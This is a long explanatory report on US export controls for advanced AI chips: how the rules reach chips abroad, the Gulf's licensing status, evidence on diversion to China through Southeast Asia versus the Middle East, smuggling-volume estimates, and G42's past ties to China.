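# Enforcing US AI chip export controls in the Middle East to stop diversion to China

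## How do US chip controls reach beyond American borders?

The United States restricts foreign sales of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and since October 2022 it has done so chiefly to keep them out of China. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and some of their neighbours are buying advanced AI chips for large data centres, and goods of every kind are shipped onward through Dubai. US officials have worried since 2023 that Chinese companies could get around the restrictions in the region, either through traders who buy chips and forward them or by renting computing time on machines that stay in the Gulf.

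In July 2026 the US gave the UAE government and a short list of companies licence-free access to AI chips. But in November it began to require licences for chips in data centres, anywhere in the world, that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. Both measures amend the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. These rules apply to chips long after they leave American possession, and to many chips that were never in it.

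### Which chips, and why

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods. The two most relevant entries are 3A090, which covers the chips themselves, and 4A090, which covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. In October 2023, BIS rewrote 3A090 into two simpler tiers, ".a" for the most powerful chips and ".b" for a range of less powerful ones (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). It also added matching paragraphs to nine other entries, so that a server containing these chips would still be controlled if the list classified it as, for example, encryption equipment.

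The measure that sorts the chips is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers it multiplies. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so in practice the result is the speed on the datasheet multiplied by the bit length.

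Nvidia's H100, a workhorse of AI data centres since 2022, makes a convenient example. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers for the standard server module. That figure assumes a shortcut that lets the chip skip zeros, and the TPP calculation ignores the shortcut, which halves the speed to 989.5. Multiply by 16 and the TPP is about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, so the answer comes out the same. The ".a" tier begins at 4,800, and the H100 is more than three times over the line. (Chips with lower scores can still fall within the tier if they pack a lot of computing into a small area of silicon.)

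The official case for the controls is military. Models trained on these chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued in 2023, can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and China wants such models in order to overtake the US armed forces. By November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the stated dangers also included cyber-espionage and disinformation. (That rule speaks of "super intelligence", or SI, where older ones have AI. The change of name follows an executive order.)

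An export licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The applicant names the goods, the buyer, the final user and the purpose, and BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. For sales that needed a licence, the 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for China and a presumption of approval for most other destinations, including the Gulf, unless the recipient was a Chinese company. Some sales qualify for a licence exception, which lets the seller export without applying if the sale meets certain conditions.

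In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. This includes the H100, the H200's predecessor. The change is somewhat at odds with the military argument for the controls, which BIS has, if anything, broadened since. Sales of these chips to Chinese buyers still require a licence, and shipping them without one remains illegal.

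### How the law follows a chip

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and it can also need a US licence. A transfer within a country is a change in who uses an item or what it is used for, without the item crossing a border. For example, a Dubai company may need a US licence to sell a server to another company in the city. Goods of American origin stay subject to these rules wherever they are and however many times they change hands.

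Controls that applied only to shipments from the United States would leave a large gap. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes most of them in Taiwan. They can be shipped from there to Dubai without passing through the United States.

The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to some chips made abroad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made chip that matches the advanced-chip entries is covered if it is the direct product of certain US-controlled technology or software, such as circuit-design software. It is also covered if it comes from a plant that is itself a product of such technology, or that has a "major component" that is. Major components include any equipment essential to production, such as testing equipment. One essential American machine on the production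 line is therefore enough, and TSMC's advanced plants have many.

The rule's second test concerns where the chip is going. In the November 2024 text, it covered chips bound for certain groups of countries, or for Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide licensing that extended this test to the whole world. BIS never enforced the plan and formally scrapped it in November 2026, but it kept that extension, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 from Taiwan is therefore now subject to roughly the same US controls as one from Arizona would be.

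A chip that falls under the rules does not always need a licence. A German company can buy that Taiwanese H100 for its own use without one. The requirement depends on where the chip is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

### Destinations: the Country Groups

BIS sorts countries into lettered and numbered Country Groups. A:5 contains close partners, and A:6 contains a second tier of partners. Groups D:1 through D:4 contain countries that raise national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3) or missile technology (D:4) concerns. D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Syria and Lebanon.

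The Gulf came under the chip controls through country group D:4, the missile list. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement from China to every country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) already listed Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman in D:4, years before the chip controls. Their listing reflects a judgement about missiles and is not evidence of whether chips are diverted from them to China.

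The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists these positions as of December 2026. The last column shows how the chip rules apply to them.

| Country | Country Groups | Does an advanced AI chip need a licence because of its destination? |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | A:5 | Yes, unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman | D:3, D:4 | Yes |
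| Israel | A:6, D:2, D:3, D:4 | No |
| China | D:1, D:3, D:4, D:5 | Yes |

Israel is on the missile list like its neighbours, but it is exempt from the licence requirement because it is also in A:6. The UAE moved from D:3 and D:4 to A:5 in July 2026. That would have ended the requirement for any other country, but BIS kept it for the UAE by name. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) exempts only approved recipients: Emirati government agencies, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American technology companies.

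### Recipients and uses

A Chinese company cannot avoid the controls by taking delivery abroad. Since November 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has applied a headquarters test, which treats a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The same test applies to Macau and the other D:5 countries. The Riyadh or Berlin subsidiary of a Shenzhen firm therefore needs a licence for an H100, even though a German firm in Berlin does not. The collapse of the AI Diffusion Rule left some exporters unsure whether the test still applied to the most powerful chips, but BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that it does.

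Other rules cover forbidden uses and named organisations, such as those on the Entity List. Exports to foreign organisations on this BIS list need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Being on the UAE's approved list does not exempt a company from these rules. Many of them depend on what the seller knew, and the regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, so a trader who avoids asking where the servers are going can still be liable.

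### Transshipment, diversion and remote access

Public argument about the Gulf tends to run together three activities that the law treats quite differently.

Transshipment is the movement of goods through an intermediate country on the way to their final destination. It is ordinary commerce and a large part of Dubai's economy. A server bound for an Indian company in Mumbai can lawfully change ships in Dubai, because the rules are based on the destination country and India is in Country Group A:5. Figures for chips passing through the Emirates are therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing on their own, though the volume of traffic does make smuggling harder to detect.

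Diversion is the unlawful movement of a controlled item to a destination, user or use that its authorisation does not cover. A diverted item may travel the same route as a lawful shipment, but its paperwork is usually false or misleading.

A company in China can use chips remotely, without importing them, by logging in to a data centre abroad and running its programs there. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity in this way was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For years, Chinese companies could therefore lawfully rent access abroad to chips they were barred from buying, and press reports of them doing so did not in themselves describe a breach of US law. The November 2026 rule limits this by requiring a licence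 for the chips that supply the service, once the service is large enough.

### Export controls and sanctions

Enforcement of the chip controls is often loosely called "sanctions enforcement", but export controls and sanctions are different. Export controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, apply when a controlled item moves or changes hands. Sanctions, which the Treasury administers, target people, companies and governments, and can forbid almost any dealing with them, whatever the goods. A note to BIS's country tables records that the Treasury runs comprehensive embargoes against Cuba and Iran and further embargoes against named persons such as designated terrorists and drug traffickers, but China is under no such embargo.

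An American company may sell office furniture or lend money to an ordinary Shenzhen technology firm, but it needs a licence to send the firm an H100. If the Treasury blocked the firm's property, the furniture sale and the loan would become unlawful too. The Treasury can also threaten foreigners with secondary sanctions for dealings that take place wholly outside the United States and involve no American product, and BIS has no close equivalent.

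The departments' roles overlap somewhat. In its announcement of the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. It is still an export control, because it amends BIS's regulations and companies that need a licence under it apply to BIS.

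### One server, from Texas to Shenzhen

Suppose a distributor in Dubai orders a server with eight H100s from a seller in Texas to keep in stock. The distributor is privately owned and not on the approved list.

Shipping a server from Texas to a distributor in Dubai is an export, and it needs a licence because the destination is the UAE and the recipient has no approval. The seller would not need a licence if the distributor were buying for G42 as the final user. If the seller knows that the server is going on to Shenzhen, the law treats the sale as an export to China from the start, and a licence for Dubai does not cover it.

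The distributor then sells the server to a second company in Dubai. This transfer within the country also needs a licence, unless the first licence already named the second company as the end user. If the second company's parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen, the headquarters test applies as well. An unlicensed sale is already diversion, even though the server has not left Dubai.

Shipping the chips from Dubai to Shenzhen is a re-export to a D:5 country and needs its own US licence, which Emirati export papers cannot replace. BIS would presumably refuse the licence, because the case-by-case review of January 2026 applies only to exports from the United States. If the journey began in Taiwan, the foreign direct product rule would require licences at the same points.

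Suppose, finally, that the server stays in Dubai and the Shenzhen company rents it. Until 19 November 2026, the rental itself needed no licence, though BIS might have attached conditions to the licence for the original sale. Since then, a licence has been required when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP. A server with eight H100s provides about 127,000 TPP, so it would take 95 such servers to exceed the threshold.

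## What evidence is there that Chinese firms obtain AI chips through the Middle East?

There is little public evidence that Chinese firms obtain AI chips through the Middle East. The example of a server sent from Texas to Shenzhen through Dubai was hypothetical, and there appears to be no public record of a real one. No known US prosecution or seizure names a Gulf country as the route for AI chips bound for China, and no press report seems to follow a particular consignment through the region. Court cases don't settle whether BIS has put a Gulf company on the Entity List for this reason, since a listing doesn't require a trial. The evidence consists of a few warnings, mostly from people reasoning about what Chinese companies might do, and one anonymous source's remark that smuggling through the UAE was already happening. By contrast, US prosecutors have described hundreds of millions of dollars'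 worth of chips going to China through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Taiwan.

### Warnings about the Gulf

In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had restricted sales of its most advanced chips to "some Middle Eastern countries". Neither Nvidia nor the government named the countries. The government gave the general reason that AI chips were "force multipliers for military modernization and human rights abuses". In DW's *US-China 'tech war'* (2023), Christopher Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, suggested that Chinese firms might see the Middle East as a way round the restrictions. He said companies such as Huawei were already expanding there. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, doubted that US officials expected Gulf governments to pass chips on deliberately. He thought officials were more worried about espionage, reverse engineering or an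 unintended transfer.

Neither man identified a chip that had gone missing. DW argued mainly by analogy. Chinese vendors had told Reuters that June that they often bought from companies registered in India, Taiwan and Singapore, and chips might reach China through the Middle East in the same way. That is a fair reason for precaution, and a licensing rule can be justified without evidence of a crime. But the argument is an inference about motive and opportunity, and most later commentary on the Gulf has added little to it.

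The most direct claim comes from a January 2025 Reuters report on a US inquiry into whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had used restricted chips. An unnamed source in the report described organised smuggling of AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE, but gave no company, chip model or quantity. Malaysia and Singapore both featured in US criminal cases later that year, which makes the claim about the UAE harder to dismiss.

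A named source, David Rybicki, who co-leads the white-collar defence practice at the law firm K&L Gates, has since given a similar account. In *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), he describes a "typical pattern" in which goods leave the United States for Turkey, the UAE or the Maldives, and then go on to Russia or China. Rybicki was talking about controlled technology in general, including the cheap components found in Russian missiles. The UAE's reputation comes largely from that trade. In September 2023, officials from the US, Britain and the European Union visited to discourage the country from sending sanctioned goods to Russia. Traders who can forward electronics to Russia could presumably forward servers to China, but Rybicki's remark is not evidence that they have.

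DeepSeek's models run in data centres in Dammam that belong to Aramco Digital, a Saudi company. *Could China gatecrash the US-Gulf AI wedding?*, an article in the news magazine *Al Majalla*, suggested that this arrangement might let DeepSeek use restricted chips there. This is speculation, and it concerns renting chips rather than buying them.

### The supercomputer at KAUST

Only one early concern involved a named institution and a specific number of chips. DW reported that King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), Saudi Arabia's leading research university, expected to receive 3,000 H100s by the end of 2023. About 20% of its students and 34% of its postdoctoral researchers were Chinese. An August 2023 press report carried by Today in the Markets added that KAUST already owned at least 200 A100s, the H100's predecessor, and was building a supercomputer, Shaheen III, with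 700 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper "superchips". The laboratory developing a large language model for the university had a mainly Chinese staff.

Two months later, Kerr, Al-Atrush and colleagues (2023) reported in *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips*, in the *Financial Times*, that Jinchao Xu, a professor at the university, had launched an Arabic language model called AceGPT with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. One person aware of the matter said that many of those involved had warned the university's leadership that its Chinese relationships could endanger the supercomputer. They feared that Washington would withhold the chips, but did not allege that anyone was sending chips to China.

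KAUST replied that AceGPT was one professor's research project and had not run on its existing supercomputer, Shaheen II. It said that it strictly controlled access to its computers, and that only its system administrator and teams from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), the American company building Shaheen III, would have access to the new machine's hardware or system software. These limits address concerns about theft well but do less to address concerns about use, because a researcher can run a program on a supercomputer without touching either the hardware or the system software. The only assurance about use is the university's more general statement that it strictly controls access.

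The US eventually let KAUST have the chips. KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East's most powerful supercomputer* (2025) reports that the university took ownership of Shaheen III's 2,800 Grace Hopper chips from HPE in October 2025, under licence conditions that BIS had imposed. KAUST's new president, Edward Byrne, had already signalled soon after his appointment that he would cut ties with China if they jeopardised access to American chips, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*.

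KAUST is often cited, rightly, as an early warning about the Gulf, but the concern was only that Chinese researchers might use chips that stayed in Saudi Arabia. None of these reports alleges that a Chinese company bought any of KAUST's chips or that any left the campus.

### The routes that prosecutors describe

The evidence for other routes is much stronger. Since August 2025, US prosecutors have announced at least five substantial cases of AI chip smuggling to China. The chip count for the first case comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), a compilation of the public allegations by the research group Epoch AI. The figures are allegations unless a defendant has admitted them.

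| Case | Announced | Chips and value | Places on the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | August 2025 | About 1,600 chips | Singapore, Malaysia |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | November 2025 | 400 A100s exported, plus two shipments that police stopped | Malaysia, Thailand |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | A US warehouse |
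| Super Micro, New York | March 2026; new indictment December 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers bought, of which at least $510 million diverted in a few weeks | Taiwan, Southeast Asia |
| Earthmade Computer, California | October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia, Singapore |

The first case is described in *5G CATS*, a proposal for tracking chips by radio (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026). Prosecutors accuse two Chinese nationals living near Los Angeles of sending Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia from October 2022, the month the controls began, until July 2025. *5G CATS* also describes the Earthmade case, in which the owner of a California server business allegedly used false end-user paperwork to send servers along the same route. The servers contained A100s and H100s, as well as powerful RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards.

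*Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) describes charges involving Janford Realtor, a Florida property company that, according to prosecutors, never took part in a property deal. Its owners allegedly found customers in China, bought chips through an electronics firm in Alabama and other suppliers, and shipped them via Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments containing 400 A100s got through between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, one of ten HPE supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s.

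The Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump announced he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China, according to The Wire China. Prosecutors in Houston allege that workers in a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a brand that does not exist, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty in the case, and Epoch AI infers from its plea deal that 1,776 H100s probably reached China.

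The biggest case involves servers from Super Micro Computer, a large Californian server maker that prosecutors have not charged. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names Wally Liaw, who co-founded the company, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker. They allegedly directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to the buyer through its facilities in Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers to satisfy inspectors.

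The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors allege that most of them went to China. The only value they give for the diverted servers is "at least approximately $510 million", for the weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. Press accounts usually describe the case as a $2.5 billion smuggling scheme, which overstates the amount specified in the charges. Sun has pleaded guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains a fugitive.

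*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) evidently counts only the $510 million toward its total. With the full $2.5 billion, the same four cases would come to almost $3 billion.

Other governments, reporters and researchers have also found evidence of diversion through Southeast Asia. In early 2025 Singapore arrested three men suspected of lying about the final destination of $390 million of servers that had gone to Malaysia. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a case that the news site The Information had uncovered. A company in eastern China wanted 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a local shell company with a website and email address, and rented data centre space to hold the chips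 in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. Some weeks later the chips went to China.

In charges from March 2026, prosecutors allege that three men planned to route servers through Thailand and ordered 750 of them for $170 million in the name of fake Thai buyers, but a supplier's compliance checks stopped the sale. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips entered China.

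C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs statistics that suggest smuggling could be much larger. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling is one possible explanation for the $3.2 billion gap, but customs records from two trading partners rarely match exactly, and the gap does not show what was shipped.

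Some chips may have reached Chinese companies lawfully. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reports that US officials fear Chinese firms used a gap in the rules to buy servers with Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced line, through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Neither account mentions the Gulf.

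### Megaspeed

The largest buyer under suspicion is Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

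The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In December 2026, a new Justice Department indictment in the Super Micro case accused Megaspeed of helping divert Nvidia technology to China while also running a cloud business (Associated Press, in Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion*, 2026). The indictment adds a defendant, Sam Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company that prosecutors link to both Megaspeed and the Chinese military. Shao allegedly helped pay for Super Micro servers and arranged their shipment to China.

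Megaspeed has said that its business is lawful and that it is investigating internally. A week before the new indictment, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter.

### How many chips reach China?

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so the published totals come from models. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They simulated two kinds of smuggling operation many times with different assumptions. In one, shell companies buy modest quantities from resellers, and in the other, cloud companies order in bulk and send part of the order on. They based the inputs on reported cases where possible. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and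 found 132 listings for controlled chips or servers, though they warn that some were probably fake.

Epoch AI's estimate, from April 2026, is the most recent. It approaches the total from two directions. One starts with the chips that smugglers have allegedly diverted:

chips smuggled ≈ chips in known allegations × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

Epoch AI's estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that comes to light. It assumes this share is about a quarter, so it counts four smuggled chips for each one in a well-founded allegation. It based that figure partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it allows for anything between 10% and 80%.

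The other approach starts with the number of dealers in China that reporters have found. It multiplies that number by the chips each dealer might sell in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use a dealer. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips.

Epoch AI measures its totals in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its speed, so a newer B200 counts as more than two. The diversion method gives a median of about 530,000 through the end of 2025, and the resale method gives about 700,000. Combining the two methods gives 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

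The annual figures below, in actual chips, come from Epoch AI's comparison of its own work with the CNAS model and a projection by the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Year | Estimate | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |

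The medians are close, but the estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS, and all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations.

Epoch AI's list of diversion allegations may count some machines twice. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 250,000 of the list's 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI treated the two as separate in April because Megaspeed seemed to have other suppliers, but prosecutors have since tied Megaspeed to purchases of Super Micro servers.

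The estimates are still useful, since even the low end implies smuggling on a large scale. But they cover chips that reach China by any route, so they don't show the Gulf's share. The known allegations account for less than half of the central estimate, and the remainder is large enough to include chips sent through a Gulf route that nobody has found.

### Why are there no Gulf cases?

Smugglers may rarely use the Gulf. The best reason to think so is that, until recently, US law made chips harder to buy there than in Southeast Asia. The licence requirement of October 2023 covered the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but generally not Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the buyer was Chinese. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors in a Los Angeles case noted that the goods' papers listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and that neither required a licence at the time. A smuggler with a shell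 company in Kuala Lumpur therefore had to deceive only a supplier, while one in Dubai would also have had to deceive BIS, or else find chips that someone had already imported under licence.

There may also have been fewer chips in the Middle East to divert. Companies owned in the region were only beginning to buy on a large scale at the end of the period the estimates cover. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced in November 2025 that G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Megaspeed alone had imported more than that combined total by then.

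Evidence from inside China also suggests that Dubai has not been a leading source of chips. This evidence does not depend on where American investigators choose to look. Selling controlled chips is legal in China, and dealers have talked to reporters fairly freely. In 2023 they named India, Taiwan and Singapore as places where their suppliers were registered. People in the trade later told the *Financial Times* that merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often shipped goods to Hong Kong and then over the border to Shenzhen. If Dubai had been a leading source, these sources would probably have mentioned it.

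Diversion through the Gulf may instead be happening without anyone having looked hard enough to find it. Grunewald and Fist argue that a lack of detailed data on smuggling does not prove its absence, because hardly anyone can collect such data. Chip companies have little incentive to find out where their products end up, and outside researchers cannot see private business records. BIS had $55 million for export enforcement in 2024 and, by their count, six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. But weak enforcement cannot fully explain the shortage of known Gulf cases, since Southeast Asia also had very little enforcement and many cases still came to light there.

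A better version of the argument is that American investigators can more easily reach cases with a link to the United States. All five of the main prosecutions involve a person or company there, which gave investigators records to search and someone to arrest. If a Taiwanese distributor sold servers to a trader in Dubai, who sent them to Shenzhen, the chips would be subject to US rules throughout, but there might be no American witness, bank account or warehouse. Rybicki also notes that most export investigations take years, so diversion through the Gulf in 2025 might not produce charges until 2027 or later.

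Researchers outside government have also mostly looked for diversion outside the Middle East. C4ADS used Southeast Asian trade data, which would not normally record a shipment from Dubai to Hong Kong. Epoch AI's customs comparison covered Malaysia. Western officials have watched Emirati trade closely, but largely because of Russia.

Seven of the cases above have a known foreign transit point (ALX, Janford, Super Micro, Earthmade, the Singapore arrests, the Malaysian broker and the failed Thai plan), and none involves the Gulf. As a rough calculation, if one in ten smuggling operations went through the Gulf and investigators were equally likely to catch any of them, there would be a 48% chance of seeing no Gulf case among seven. If one in three did, the chance would fall to about 6%. For the reasons just given, investigators are probably less likely to catch Gulf operations than others, so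 the 6% figure is probably too low.

On this evidence, the Gulf was probably not a main route for smuggled chips up to 2025. Some chips may still have gone through the UAE, as the Reuters source said, and the public record could easily look the same whether or not they did.

Past patterns may also be a poor guide to the future, because the legal difference that favoured Southeast Asia is disappearing. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Four months earlier it had lifted the requirement for approved companies in the UAE. Most traders in Dubai still need a licence, but their competitors in Kuala Lumpur now need one too.

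## Why did G42's ties to China become the test case?

In January 2024 the chairman of a House committee asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, on the Entity List. In July 2026 the department instead added the company to the short list of recipients in the UAE that can get advanced AI chips without a licence. Nothing made public between those dates settled whether the early suspicions about its ties to China were right. But G42 had given up Chinese equipment and Chinese shareholdings, and had accepted American money with conditions attached.

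The deal G42 made with Microsoft in 2024 became a model, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, traces the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 to it. But the argument over G42 has mostly been about its loyalties, and no one seems to have publicly alleged that it ever sent an AI chip to China.

### Who owns G42

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, founded G42 in 2018 and chairs it. His private investment firm, Royal Group, is G42's parent company, according to Bloomberg (2024). The Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and Microsoft hold smaller stakes. The chief executive, Peng Xiao, was born in China and studied in the United States. He gave up his American citizenship and is now an Emirati.

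G42 formed its cloud computing subsidiary, Core42, in October 2023 by merging three of its businesses. Khazna builds and runs data centres, and G42 bought it from Mubadala in 2020. MGX is an investment company that the Abu Dhabi government launched in March 2024, with G42 and Mubadala as founding partners. Tahnoon also oversees MGX, which figures in the dispute over Emirati money and World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

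Outsiders can struggle to tell which part of Tahnoon's holdings owns what. In 2024 International Holding Company (IHC), a listed conglomerate that he chairs and Royal Group mostly owns, said in a filing that it had acquired a controlling stake in G42. An IHC spokesperson then told Bloomberg that the deal had never gone through.

### Suppliers, shareholdings and joint projects

The Huawei connection is older than G42. Xiao previously ran Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance company DarkMatter that is unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name. The Wire China found from corporate records and press releases that Pegasus opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015 and agreed in 2017 to develop smart-city and public safety technology with Huawei. Huawei later supplied technology infrastructure to G42.

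G42 began investing in China in 2019, when it bought into HeyGears, a 3D printing company, and Jollychic, an online retailer that sold to the Middle East. It also opened subsidiaries in Shanghai and Beijing. Both were run by Zhang Xiaoping, a former chief operating officer of Yitu, an AI company that the US had sanctioned over the surveillance of Uyghurs. In 2022 G42 helped set up a $10 billion technology fund, 42XFund, which hired a former JD.com executive to run its Shanghai office. By early 2023 the fund had bought more than $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to Jiemian's *UAE-based AI company invests in ByteDance*. The fund also invested in JD Industrials, part of the JD.com group.

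The joint projects were mostly medical. In 2020 G42 ran trials of a Covid vaccine with the state-owned Chinese company Sinopharm, and the two companies later made the vaccine in Abu Dhabi. G42 also distributed Covid tests with BGI Genomics, another Chinese company. The Emirati government donated tens of thousands of these tests to Nevada. Federal officials warned the state not to use them in case China was collecting Americans' genetic data. Outside medicine, G42's subsidiary Presight, which sells data analysis to police forces, made an agreement with the Singapore arm of Tongdun, a Chinese AI company.

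No one has shown that any of G42's ties to China were illegal, and some were ordinary. American investors, for example, held much more of ByteDance than G42 did. G42 was unusual because its chairman ran a foreign country's national security apparatus and because it wanted large numbers of American chips.

### The warnings of 2023

On 27 November 2023 the *New York Times* published *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China*, the first detailed account of what US intelligence agencies thought of G42. Mazzetti and Wong (2023) reported that the CIA and other agencies had warned about the company's work with Chinese companies, including Huawei. American officials feared that G42 could pass sensitive technology and genetic data to China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had raised the matter with Tahnoon, and officials had discussed sanctions. The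 CIA had also written a classified report on Xiao.

The account relied on unnamed officials. It described a possible channel but did not identify any chip or data set that had gone through it. G42 told the newspaper that it complied with US rules and was willing to keep talking to American agencies. Two days later, an interviewer at a conference in Abu Dhabi asked Xiao about the article, and he said he hadn't finished reading it, according to Fortune (2023).

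Some of the suspicion of G42 was about the UAE, because the company was so close to the Emirati state. Early in the Biden administration, US officials showed their Emirati counterparts satellite images of what they believed was a Chinese military base under construction in the UAE. The Emiratis said the site was a commercial port, then suspended the work.

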